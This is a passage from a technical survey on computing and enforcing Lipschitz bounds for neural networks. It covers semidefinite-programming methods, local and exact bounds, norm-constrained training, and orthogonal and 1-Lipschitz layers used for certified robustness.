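A deeper network needs a larger matrix, with a diagonal block for each layer and non-zero off-diagonal blocks only between neighbouring layers. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) shows that, for one hidden layer, the condition always has a solution if $\rho$ is large enough. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) gives multipliers for any depth that produce exactly the product bound, so the optimal bound is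 at least as tight. With a separate multiplier for each unit, rescaling the layers doesn't change the optimal bound, so LipSDP is also at least as tight as the best rescaled product.

LipSDP's running time rises steeply with the number of units. For one hidden layer, Fazlyab and colleagues report 5 seconds for 500 units and 735 seconds for 3,000. This is close to the cubic growth that ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) describe in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 56 × 56 image has about 200,000 units. At cubic growth, that one layer would take around seven years on the same machine, even with enough memory. A faster version, LipSDP-Layer, uses a single multiplier per layer, but it still took 473 seconds for 3,000 units and can't rescale units individually.

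Splitting the network into pieces and multiplying their bounds is much faster. Using pieces of five layers, Fazlyab and colleagues handled 500 layers of 100 units in about 12 minutes with one multiplier per unit and 4 minutes with one per layer. But this produces about 100 pieces, and multiplying their bounds again assumes that the worst directions line up at every join. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) avoids that assumption by using the pattern of zeros in the large matrix to replace its constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. The gain in speed grows with depth.

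### The flaw in the most accurate version

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed LipSDP-Network, a version that adds a constraint for every pair of units. They reported that its bounds almost matched a lower bound. However, *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that this version can give a number below the true Lipschitz constant.

The pair constraints assume that the slope condition also holds for the difference between two units' changes. Suppose the input to one ReLU rises from $-1.5$ to 0 and the input to another rises from 0 to 1. The inputs change by 1.5 and 1, a difference of 0.5. The outputs change by 0 and 1, a difference of $-1$. The ratio is $-2$, outside the slope condition's range of 0 to 1.

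The error can make the bound worthless. Pauli and colleagues built a network of two tanh units that closely follows a cosine curve, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. The faulty program accepts any positive number, however small, as a bound for this network. They correct the program by allowing only a diagonal matrix of multipliers, which removes the pair constraints. The versions with one multiplier per unit or per layer already meet this condition, so they remain valid. Whether a published LipSDP figure can be trusted therefore depends on which version produced it.

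The lower bound in the original comparison is the norm of the product of the weight matrices without the activations. This norm can exceed a ReLU network's true Lipschitz constant, so it is not always a valid lower bound.

### Passing an ellipsoid from layer to layer

Solving a separate semidefinite program for each layer would take much less computation, but ul Abdeen and colleagues prove that fully independent programs only return each layer's spectral norm. To get a tighter bound than the product of these norms, each program has to use some information about directions from the one before it.

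The method in *ECLipsE* (2024) does this with an ellipsoid. If two inputs are at most 1 apart, the product bound encloses the difference between their activations in a ball at every layer and records only the radius. ECLipsE encloses it in an ellipsoid, which can be long in the directions that the layers so far have stretched and short in the others. A matrix $M_k$ describes the ellipsoid at layer $k$, starting from $M_0=I$. For slopes between 0 and 1, Kuang and colleagues write the update as

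$$M_k=\Lambda_k-\tfrac14\Lambda_kW_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top\Lambda_k,$$

where $\Lambda_k$ is a diagonal matrix of multipliers that keeps $M_k$ positive definite. The difference $\Delta_k$ between the activations at layer $k$ then satisfies

$$\Delta_k^\top M_k\Delta_k\le\Delta_{k-1}^\top M_{k-1}\Delta_{k-1}.$$

Chaining these inequalities from the input to the last hidden layer gives a Lipschitz bound, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W_KM_{K-1}^{-1}W_K^\top$.

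For the first two layers of the alternating network, $A$ followed by $B$, the product bound is 4. The multipliers $\tfrac12$ and 8 give an ellipse with semi-axes of length 2 along the first axis and $\tfrac12$ along the second. $B$ halves the long semi-axis and doubles the short one, which turns the ellipse into a circle of radius 1, so the multipliers give an exact bound of 1.

ECLipsE chooses each $\Lambda_k$ with a small semidefinite program that takes the next layer into account, so its computation grows in proportion to depth. Because it doesn't choose all the multipliers together, its bound can be looser than LipSDP's. *ECLipsE* reports comparable bounds computed much faster. The method has to unroll convolutions into large dense layers, and the paper leaves residual networks to future work.

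ECLipsE-Fast needs no semidefinite program. It uses the same multiplier for every unit in a layer, $\lambda_k=2/\|W_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top\|_2$, so its main computation is one norm per layer. With this formula, the final bound never exceeds the product. For the two-layer example it gives 2.87, which is tighter than 4 but looser than 1 because the two units must share a multiplier.

Syed and Hu point out that this choice of $\lambda_k$ ignores the next layer and is generally not the best. They prove that multiplying it by any number between 0 and 2 still gives a valid bound. In the two-layer example, a factor of 1.88 lowers the bound from 2.87 to 2.12. Another of their formulas gives each unit its own multiplier, based on the sum of the absolute values in its row of $W_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top$. In the same example, it gives the exact value of 1. None of their formulas always gives the tightest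 bound, but all the bounds are valid, so an engineer can compute several and keep the smallest. In their tests, this consistently improved on ECLipsE-Fast.

### Restricting the input

All the methods so far bound the network over every possible input. Certifying a prediction around one photograph requires only a local bound, which can be much smaller because many ReLU units never switch near that photograph.

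Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, tighten the ellipsoid method by using slope limits that hold near a given input. They start with a ball of radius $r$ around the input and run the network once at the centre. At each layer, the ellipsoid gives a Lipschitz bound $\ell_i$ for the input to each unit $i$, so that input differs from its value at the centre by at most $r\ell_i$. If a ReLU unit's input is 0.5 at the centre and $\ell_i=3$, a radius of 0.1 keeps it between 0.2 and 0.8, so the unit is always on and its slope is exactly 1. At a radius of 0.2, the range is $-0.1$ to 1.1 and the slope could be 0 or 1. The method uses the narrower slope limits to compute the next ellipsoid. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower limits never make the LipSDP bound worse.

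If a tanh unit's input stays between 1 and 2, its slope is between 0.07 and 0.42 instead of between 0 and 1. Xu and Sivaranjani's printed formula takes the largest slope from the end of the input range closer to zero. This fails if the range contains zero, where the slope is 1, so an implementation should handle that case separately.

Because the values at the centre depend on the biases, a local method can detect cancellation that a global one misses. In the 100-unit network that computes $50(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1))$, every unit is active when $x$ lies between 4 and 6. The output does not change over that interval, so the local Lipschitz constant is zero, although the global one is 50.

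Xu and Sivaranjani report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite methods, and bounds significantly tighter than global ones. For small enough regions, the bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, which is the lowest value any valid local bound can take. Their fastest variant replaces the small semidefinite programs with formulas, but this requires resetting positive lower slope limits to zero. A ReLU unit that is certainly on is then treated as if it might be off, which loses some of the benefit.

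A local bound can't certify anything beyond its own region. Suppose the margin is 10 and the local bound is 20 within a radius of 0.1. The margin formula gives 0.35, but only 0.1 is certified. If the bound rises to 50 within a radius of 0.3, the formula gives 0.14, all of which is certified because it falls inside the region. The best region size is somewhere in between, and finding it requires computing the bound several times for each image.

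Local bounds are also less useful for explanations than for predictions. SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image about 5.5, far outside a ball of radius 0.14. SHAP replaces whole features, which can also move the input a long way. The stability bounds for both methods need an $L$ that holds at these distant inputs, so a local constant around the original image can't replace the global one.

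### Exact methods

Branch and bound can find the exact Lipschitz constant of a small ReLU network. It starts with an upper bound for the whole input region, then picks a unit that could be on or off in that region and computes a separate bound for each case. The larger of the two is a valid bound for the whole region and is often lower than the original. The algorithm keeps splitting the case with the highest bound and discards any case whose bound is below a slope it has already found at some input. It stops when the highest remaining bound equals the steepest slope found, but stopping sooner still gives a valid bound.

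In the worst case, each undecided unit doubles the number of cases. Kuang and colleagues list exact methods based on branch and bound and on mixed-integer programming, all of which can take exponential time. They also cite an October 2026 method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that adds an exponential-time search to semidefinite programming to tighten the bound from semidefinite programming. These methods are more practical for small regions, where most units are certain to be on or off.

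### How much of the gap closes

For trained networks, the improvement per layer is small. The last column of the table gives the total gain as an average factor per layer that has weights.

| Network | Layers | Method | Product bound | Tightened bound | Gain per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense (Kuang and colleagues) | 3 | Rescaling | 26.78 | 21.94 | 1.07 |
| MNIST, dense (Kuang and colleagues) | 3 | ECLipsE | 26.78 | 17.88 | 1.14 |
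| Two inputs, dense (Scaman and Virmaux) | 10 | SeqLip | 19,248 | 2,463 | 1.23 |
| MNIST, convolutional (Scaman and Virmaux) | 10 | Greedy SeqLip | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 1.19 |
| AlexNet (Scaman and Virmaux) | 8 | Greedy SeqLip | 36.2 million | 5.45 million | 1.27 |

The greedy figures are estimates, not proven bounds, and the AlexNet ones were computed as if overlapping max pooling were 1-Lipschitz. ResNet-50's product would have to shrink by a factor of about 6.3 per layer to reach the sampled lower bound. At AlexNet's rate of 1.27, fifty layers would shrink it by a factor of about 140,000, or five of the 40 orders of magnitude needed. Networks with random weights may leave more room for tightening. Kuang and colleagues cite a 100-layer example from Fazlyab and colleagues in which the product was more than $10^{20}$ times too high, which is a factor of at least 1.6 per layer.

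No global method that ignores biases can close all of the remaining gap. Kuang and colleagues prove that ignoring them can loosen the bound by a factor proportional to the width at every layer. For the 100-unit layer whose outputs cancel, LipSDP halves the product bound to 50, the lowest bound such a method can give. For a chain of five such layers, the lowest is $50^5$, or about 310 million.

Even a perfect bounding method can't go below the network's true Lipschitz constant. If the margins of the ten-layer network with two inputs are too small for the slope that the grid search found, the weights have to change. Fazlyab and colleagues found that digit classifiers trained to resist perturbations had lower LipSDP bounds than ordinarily trained ones. The bounds fell further when the classifiers were trained against larger perturbations, but so did accuracy.

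## Constraining layer norms during training

The least disruptive way to lower a network's true Lipschitz constant is to keep an ordinary architecture and control its layer norms during training. These methods have improved image generation, test accuracy and resistance to simple attacks, mostly in networks whose global bound was vacuous or unproven. Training against the product of all the layer norms helps produce a useful bound for an ordinary architecture.

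### Four update rules

Spectral normalisation fixes each norm at 1. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, replace every weight matrix $W$ with

$$\bar W=\frac{W}{\|W\|_2}.$$

The optimiser still updates $W$, but the network computes with $\bar W$. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\bar W$, and $u$ and $v$ are the output and input directions of the largest stretch, the gradient with respect to $W$ is

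$$\frac{1}{\|W\|_2}\big(G-\langle G,\bar W\rangle\,uv^\top\big),$$

where $\langle G,\bar W\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The second term cancels any push to enlarge the whole matrix, which would have no effect after the division. Miyato and colleagues interpret it as a penalty that stops a layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction.

Projection sets a ceiling instead of a fixed value. After each training step, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, apply

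$$W\leftarrow\frac{W}{\max(1,\ \|W\|/c)},$$

which leaves the matrix alone if its norm is below the limit $c$ and otherwise scales it down to $c$.

A penalty adds a cost for large norms to the training loss. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\sum_k\|W_k\|_2^2$, where $\mu$ sets the strength. With learning rate $\eta$, the extra step for each matrix is

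$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\mu\,\|W\|_2\,uv^\top.$$

This multiplies the largest singular value by $1-\eta\mu$ and leaves the others unchanged, whereas ordinary weight decay shrinks them all.

The Parseval penalty pulls every singular value towards 1. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, penalise the distance between $WW^\top$ and the identity matrix, and follow each ordinary update with one small step on that penalty:

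$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^\top W.$$

A singular value $s$ becomes $s+\beta s(1-s^2)$, so values above 1 shrink and values below 1 grow. In residual blocks, a weighted average of the shortcut and the branch replaces their sum, which stops the bound from doubling at each block.

The matrix with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$, whose singular values are 6.708 and 2.236, shows how much the rules differ. One application of each gives:

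| Rule | Setting | New singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | none | 1 and 0.333 |
| Projection | $c=4$ | 4 and 1.333 |
| Spectral-norm penalty | $\eta\mu=0.001$ | 6.701 and 2.236 |
| Parseval step | $\beta=0.0003$ | 6.620 and 2.233 |

Spectral normalisation and projection enforce a bound if they use each layer's true norm. For $K$ layers, the bound is 1 with normalisation and $c^K$ with projection. The two penalties favour small norms but don't guarantee them, because the training loss can counteract the penalties. For example, if the loss raises a singular value by 0.001 at every step, the value can settle near 1.7 under a Parseval step with $\beta=0.0003$. The network still has a valid product bound, but finding its value requires computing the norms after training.

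For convolutions, the original versions of spectral normalisation and the spectral-norm penalty used the norm of the reshaped kernel. This is only a lower bound on the norm of the convolution, so neither method controls the true Lipschitz constant. Gouk and colleagues estimate the norm of the convolution itself, and Cisse and colleagues scale down each layer's output to allow for overlapping patches.

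### Penalties on the input gradient

Rules that act on the weights affect the network at every input. A gradient penalty acts on the slope only at sampled inputs. The version that Miyato and colleagues tested as a rival adds

$$\mu\,\mathbb E_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla D(\hat x)\|_2-1)^2\big]$$

to the loss of the discriminator $D$, the network in a generative adversarial network (GAN) that learns to detect fakes. Each $\hat x$ is a random blend of a real image and a generated one. For classifiers, Yoshida and Miyato describe a penalty on the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, averaged over the training inputs.

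These penalties measure the slope of the whole network at sampled points, so they avoid the looseness that comes from multiplying the layers' bounds. But they cannot support a global bound, because the network may be much steeper between the samples.

In GAN training, the sampled points also move as the generator changes. Miyato and colleagues found that the gradient penalty failed to train good GANs at high learning rates, where spectral normalisation still worked. The penalty was also slower, because each step needs another forward and backward pass. They suggest the two methods could be combined, since spectral normalisation acts globally and the gradient penalty acts locally.

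### What the methods improved

Spectral normalisation became popular because it stabilised GAN training. Miyato and colleagues compared GANs on CIFAR-10 using the inception score, an automatic rating of image quality and variety. Spectral normalisation scored 7.42, compared with 6.68 for the gradient penalty. A penalty that pushes the weights towards orthogonality did about as well as spectral normalisation, scoring 7.40. On ImageNet, GANs without normalisation collapsed early in training, while those with spectral normalisation produced recognisable images.

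Without extra tuning, GANs did better with the norm of the reshaped kernel than with the convolution's true norm, so a tight or even valid Lipschitz bound does not explain the success of spectral normalisation. *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* connects the stable gradients to LeCun initialisation, which sets the scale of the starting weights so that gradients do not vanish early in training, whereas spectral normalisation maintains a suitable scale throughout.

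The evidence on generalisation also comes from networks without useful bounds. Yoshida and Miyato trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. With batches of 4,096 images, their penalty raised test accuracy from 63.9% to 69.7%, while weight decay raised it to 67.1%. With batches of 64, weight decay did slightly better, at 71.8% against 70.9%.

Gouk and colleagues got their largest gains by combining projection with batch normalisation. On CIFAR-100, a VGG19-style network reached 64.17% accuracy with batch normalisation alone and 70.19% with both. Projection alone raised accuracy only from 56.14% to 57.51%. On CIFAR-10, they limited the norm of each layer to 4 for the same kind of network. Over 19 layers, this allows a bound of $4^{19}\approx2.7\times10^{11}$, which is too large to guarantee a prediction at any realistic margin, but accuracy still rose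 slightly, from 88.39% to 88.98%.

*MaxGain* (2018) limits how much each layer stretches the data that passes through it, rather than setting a global bound on how much the layer could stretch any vector. This also improved generalisation on several datasets. A network can generalise better if its output varies less around realistic inputs, however it behaves elsewhere.

Cisse and colleagues attacked their networks with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. On CIFAR-100, with perturbations about 1% as long as the image vector, accuracy was 55.41% for a Parseval network, 44.62% for an ordinary network and 56.71% for an ordinary network trained on attacked images. At about 2.2% of the image's length, accuracy fell to 41.19%, 34.49% and 51.78%, respectively. Parseval training helped against this attack, but a one-step attack misses errors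 that a longer search would find, so these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

### Training against the whole product

A limit on each layer treats all layers alike, although a guarantee depends only on their product and the margins. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, put both into the training loss. Their networks, called GloRo Nets, have an extra class that means "not certified at radius $\epsilon$". Let $L_i$ be a Lipschitz bound on the score of class $i$, obtained by multiplying layer norms, and let $c$ now be the predicted class. The score of the extra class is

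$$f_\bot(x)=\max_{i\ne c}\big(f_i(x)+(L_i+L_c)\,\epsilon\big).$$

This assumes that within distance $\epsilon$ the winning score falls and every rival score rises as far as possible. If $f_\bot(x)$ is still below $f_c(x)$, the prediction cannot change within that distance. For example, with scores of 5 and 3, $L_i=L_c=1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the extra score is 4 and the prediction is certified. At $\epsilon=1.5$ the extra score is 6, so the network abstains. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that bounds the difference between two scores directly.

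No training image has the extra class as its correct label, so the usual classification loss pushes $f_\bot$ down. Training can lower $f_\bot$ by widening the margins or by reducing the layer norms. Rescaling all the scores does not help, because it leaves the certified radii unchanged.

Constraining the layer norms during training made the product bound much tighter. On MNIST, a search found a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that was 83% of the product bound, so the product bound was at most 1.2 times the true constant. Across the datasets tested, estimates of the local constant around the data were 6% to 35% of the global bound, compared with almost zero for ordinary networks. The MNIST network had a certified robust accuracy of 63% at a radius of 1.58, then the best result for a deterministic guarantee.

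A global bound must cover steep regions far from any data, so it can certify fewer points than local bounds on the same classifier. Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier's local constants certify a finite set of points at radius $\epsilon$, there is another classifier whose global constant certifies the same points. Certified points with different labels must be more than $2\epsilon$ apart, which leaves room to build a classifier whose score grows at a steady rate with distance from the boundary between the labels. Its slope is the same everywhere, so the global constant is no larger than the local ones. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a classifier, or that the product bound will be tight if it does.

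Kuang and colleagues attribute the tightening to large networks' ability to represent the same function with many different sets of weights. Training can therefore often lower the product while barely changing the function, much as rescaling does for the 20-layer network that alternates $A$ and $B$. A penalty on the product makes training favor weights with a smaller product, which an ordinary loss does not do.

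### The quadrature study

Kuang and colleagues tested this idea in 2026 with a new activation function and a penalty on the product. Their quadrature activation turns each input $x$ into two outputs, $\cos x$ and $\sin x$. The squares of their slopes, $-\sin x$ and $\cos x$, add up to 1, so a small change in any input produces an output change of the same length, and no unit can go dead the way a ReLU unit can.

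The activation also makes biases unnecessary, because

$$w\sin(x+b)=(w\sin b)\cos x+(w\cos b)\sin x.$$

The bias becomes part of the weights, so the norm reflects any cancellation. For instance, $\sin x+\sin(x+\pi)$ is always zero, and in the new form both of its weights are zero. Each unit also has a trainable scale $s$ and outputs $s\cos(x/s)$ and $s\sin(x/s)$, which changes the function without changing the bound.

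Training minimises the loss plus $\mu P$, where $P$ is the product of the layer norms. Every 200 steps, the method multiplies $\mu$ by $P/L^*$, where $L^*$ is the target bound. If the product is twice the target, $\mu$ doubles, and if it is below the target, $\mu$ decreases.

The main experiment used MNIST images and networks with a hidden width of 100. Kuang and colleagues set ten target bounds between 10 and 100 and trained for 200 epochs at each. They compared the quadrature network with an ordinary ReLU network under the same penalty, and with four designs that meet the target by construction (Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL). They measured training loss, averaged over roughly the last thousand batches. For the penalised networks, the average included only steps at which the product met the target.

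The quadrature network had the lowest loss at the seven targets of 21.5 and above, and CPL had the lowest loss at 10, 12.9 and 16.7. The table shows five of the ten targets.

| Target bound | Best purpose-built design | ReLU with product penalty | Quadrature with product penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.05\times10^{-4}$ (CPL) | $3.30\times10^{-3}$ | $5.48\times10^{-4}$ |
| 16.7 | $3.16\times10^{-5}$ (CPL) | $3.22\times10^{-4}$ | $3.66\times10^{-5}$ |
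| 21.5 | $9.85\times10^{-6}$ (Sandwich) | $8.39\times10^{-5}$ | $8.97\times10^{-6}$ |
| 46.4 | $8.02\times10^{-7}$ (Sandwich) | $9.28\times10^{-7}$ | $2.07\times10^{-7}$ |
| 100 | $2.09\times10^{-8}$ (Sandwich) | $1.52\times10^{-8}$ | $8.40\times10^{-9}$ |

The ReLU column helps separate the effect of the penalty from that of the activation. At the three loosest targets, even the ReLU network had a lower loss than all four purpose-built designs. At the tightest target, its loss was six times that of the quadrature network, so the activation made a large difference there.

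These differences in loss had little effect on test accuracy, which was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every target. The study doesn't report certified robust accuracy, but the losses allow a rough estimate of the certified radii. When one rival class dominates, the loss is about $e^{-M}$ for a margin $M$. At a target of 100, the Sandwich and quadrature losses correspond to margins of 17.7 and 18.6 and radii of about 0.125 and 0.132. At a target of 10, the radii are about 0.57 for CPL and 0.53 for quadrature. By this estimate, certified radii are largest at the tight targets, where CPL performs best.

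In the second experiment, Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress MNIST images to between 8 and 128 numbers and then reconstruct them. A perfect autoencoder has to preserve small differences between images, so a network with a bound of 1 would have to reach that bound exactly. The quadrature network had the lowest reconstruction error at every size, 12% to 24% below principal component analysis, the best linear method. The seven other networks at best roughly matched principal component analysis, and the penalised ReLU network was worse at every size above 8.

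The bound of 1 in this experiment applies to a distance that each network learned during training, defined by a matrix $U$. In Euclidean distance, the bound is multiplied by the condition number of $U$, which the method does not limit. The comparison between the networks is still fair because they all learned their own distance, but the comparison with principal component analysis is less even because it met the bound in the Euclidean norm.

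A search for steep pairs of inputs found slopes of 0.52 to 0.76 in the quadrature autoencoders, whose product bounds were 0.97 to 0.99. The bounds were therefore at most about 1.9 times too high. This is strong evidence that multiplying layer norms can give a useful bound. The common view that it can't rests largely on networks trained without anything to keep the product small, such as the ResNet-50 with its gap of 40 orders of magnitude.

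But the quadrature networks had only three layers of weights. A factor of 1.9 over three layers is about 1.23 per layer, and at that rate a 50-layer product would be about 34,000 times too high. Leino and colleagues used larger networks, on datasets up to Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but neither study shows that the product stays tight at the depth of ResNet-50.

### Signs that a constraint is failing

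Underestimated norms are easy to miss because the training code reports that every layer meets its limit. Gouk and colleagues used one step of power iteration per update, and when they later ran it to convergence, some layers exceeded the limit of 4. Miyato and colleagues measured norms between 1 and 1.05 in layers that should have had norm 1. If each of 50 layers had norm 1.05, the product would be about 11.5 instead of 1. Runkel and colleagues point out that overestimating a norm is safe, because dividing by too large a number leaves the layer below its limit. For a strict guarantee, Gouk and colleagues recommend the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm, which software can compute exactly from sums of absolute weights. The certificate then applies to perturbations measured in that norm.

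Training with a penalty can also leave the product slightly above its target. One of the ten quadrature classifiers finished at 77.60 against a target of 77.43. Saving the most recent weights that met the target avoids this problem.

If activations and gradients shrink steadily from layer to layer, the constraint is suppressing the signal. Runkel and colleagues describe relaxing it by multiplying each normalised layer by a constant $C$, or by $C\tanh(t)$ with a trainable $t$, which lets the layer learn any norm up to $C$. But these factors also multiply the network's Lipschitz bound. Restoring the usual starting norm of 2.83 in 50 square ReLU layers would also restore the product of layer norms to about $4\times10^{22}$.

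Poor accuracy on the training data suggests that the limit is too tight or that the optimiser cannot find a good fit within it. Gouk and colleagues fitted networks to the curve $\sin x+\tfrac15\cos19x$. With a limit of 1 per layer, the networks failed to fit even the slow sine wave, although a sine has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. They suspect the optimiser caused this, but signal loss in the ReLU layers could have contributed. Penalties can fail more abruptly. On photographs of house numbers, one residual network reached only 9.09% accuracy with the spectral-norm penalty, about what random guessing among ten digits would give, and 97.92% without it.

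A network can also reduce a penalty on the product of the layers' norms by shrinking its scores, which lowers the bound without enlarging any certified radius. Shrinking the scores reduces the margins and so raises the classification loss, but a strong penalty can outweigh that increase. Tracking the certified radii alongside the bound during training reveals the problem.

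## Building networks from layers with tight bounds

Training against the product of layer norms kept the bound within a factor of about 1.9 in networks with three layers of weights, but even modest looseness at each layer compounds into a very loose bound over 50 layers. A stricter approach is to build the network from layers whose bounds can be multiplied without adding looseness. Each layer is 1-Lipschitz by design, and the Lipschitz constant of the whole network stays close to 1 at any depth. The largest network of this kind certifies 41.2% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 36/255, but its ordinary accuracy is only 57.0%.

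### Preserving the length of the gradient

Backpropagation computes an input gradient by multiplying by the transpose of each layer's Jacobian, from the output back to the input. A 1-Lipschitz layer cannot lengthen the gradient. If no layer shortens it either, a gradient that starts with length 1 still has length 1 at the input, and the network's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, the same as the product of the layer bounds. Keeping the gradient's length unchanged is called gradient-norm preservation.

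ReLU lacks this property because it deletes the part of the gradient that passes through units that are off. In *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse study networks whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activation is ReLU, tanh or any other 1-Lipschitz function that never decreases and acts on each unit separately. They show that if the gradient of such a network has length 1 at almost every input, the network must be linear. With ReLU, the gradient keeps its length only if every unit that carries part of it is on, and a network whose units are all on computes a linear function.

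ReLU networks whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 cannot represent even $|x|$, although its slope is 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at 0. The usual construction, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, has two weight matrices of norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of their norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2.

Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with sorting. Their activation, GroupSort, divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, and it turns $(a,b)$ into $(\max(a,b),\min(a,b))$. Sorting only reorders numbers, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. The activation is still nonlinear, because the order depends on the input. MaxMin computes $|x|$ with a product bound of 1:

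$$x\;\to\;\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(x,-x)\;\to\;\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|x|,-|x|)\;\to\;|x|.$$

The first step multiplies by a column of norm 1, the second sorts, and the third multiplies by the row $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which also has norm 1.

To measure the difference, they trained 1-Lipschitz networks to reproduce cones of slope 1 in many dimensions, with a score of 1 for a perfect fit. With 128 inputs and seven layers, ReLU scored 0.60, MaxMin 0.95 and a version that sorts the whole layer 1.00. With 512 inputs, the scores were 0.49, 0.88 and 1.00. They also trained digit classifiers with a Lipschitz bound of 10. The steepest slope they observed was about 8 in the ReLU network and much closer to 10 in the GroupSort network. In the worst case, about a tenth of the ReLU network's units were on for every image, which made those units linear.

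### Orthogonal weight matrices

The weights have to preserve the gradient's length too. Spectral normalisation doesn't ensure this, since it changed the singular values of the matrix with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$ from 6.708 and 2.236 to 1 and 0.333. A square matrix preserves all lengths only if it is orthogonal, with every singular value equal to 1. Anil and colleagues prove that if a network with spectral norms of at most 1 has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, we can replace its weight matrices with ones whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function.

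An ordinary gradient step makes an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal. Most methods therefore train an unrestricted matrix $V$ and convert it into an orthogonal one each time the network runs. Björck's method does this by repeating

$$W\leftarrow W\big(I+\tfrac12(I-W^\top W)\big),$$

which turns a singular value $s$ into $s(3-s^2)/2$. Starting from 1 and 0.333, the larger value stays at 1 and the smaller one rises to 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.9985. Anil and colleagues used two or three steps during training and 15 or more at the end.

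Two other methods start from a skew-symmetric matrix, one with $A^\top=-A$, such as $A=V-V^\top$. The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential both turn it into an orthogonal matrix:

$$Q=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}\qquad\text{or}\qquad Q=\exp(A)=I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\cdots$$

For the Cayley transform, $Q^\top=(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)$. The factors of $Q^\top$ and $Q$ all commute, so $Q^\top Q=I$. If $A$ has rows $(0,-1)$ and $(1,0)$, the Cayley transform gives a quarter turn and the exponential a turn of one radian, about 57 degrees.

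The Cayley transform needs a matrix inverse, while the exponential is an infinite series that software has to cut short. Stopping after the $A^2$ term in this example would multiply every length by $\sqrt{1.25}\approx1.12$, so the layer would no longer be 1-Lipschitz. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, cite earlier evidence that this can happen in convolutions built from a truncated exponential. Their own layer avoids iteration with the formula

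$$W=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

Here $V$ has fewer columns than rows. The matrix $P=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by those columns, and $W=I-2P$ reverses the vector's component in that space. Reversing it twice restores the original vector, so $W^2=I$, and since $W$ is symmetric, it is orthogonal. For the single column $(3,4)$, $W$ has rows $(0.28,-0.96)$ and $(-0.96,-0.28)$. A 90-degree rotation is not symmetric, so one such block reflector can't produce it, but two in a row can.

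Convolutions need an extra step because making the kernel orthogonal doesn't make the convolution orthogonal. For a convolution that wraps around the image, the Cayley or block-reflector formula applies to each frequency's matrix in the Fourier transform, but the network then has to transform to the frequency domain and back at every layer, even after training. *Orthogonium*, a software library by Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), avoids these transforms by constructing ordinary kernels that give orthogonal convolutions. Its default layer takes at most 1.13 times as long as an unconstrained convolution on ImageNet.

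The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) needs even less computation. It divides column $i$ of $V$ by the square root of $\sum_j|V^\top V|_{ij}$, which guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1 without any inverse or iteration. For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and ½, AOL gives the identity, while spectral normalisation gives 1 and ¼. AOL doesn't always improve on spectral normalisation. For the matrix with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$, both sums are 45 and the two methods give the same result.

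### Bounding a layer together with its activation

ReLU becomes usable again if one bound covers the weights and the activation jointly. The convex potential layer, or CPL, from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* computes

$$f(x)=x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^\top\sigma(Wx+b),$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU or another activation with slopes between 0 and 1. It looks like a residual block, and the usual rule for residual blocks gives a bound of 3. In fact it is 1-Lipschitz for every $W$ and $b$.

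To prove this, take two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. Let $\Delta v=W\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$ be the resulting differences before and after the activation, and write $s=\|W\|_2^2$. The outputs differ by $\Delta x-\tfrac2sW^\top\Delta z$, which has squared length

$$\|\Delta x\|^2-\frac4s\,\Delta v^\top\Delta z+\frac{4}{s^2}\|W^\top\Delta z\|^2.$$

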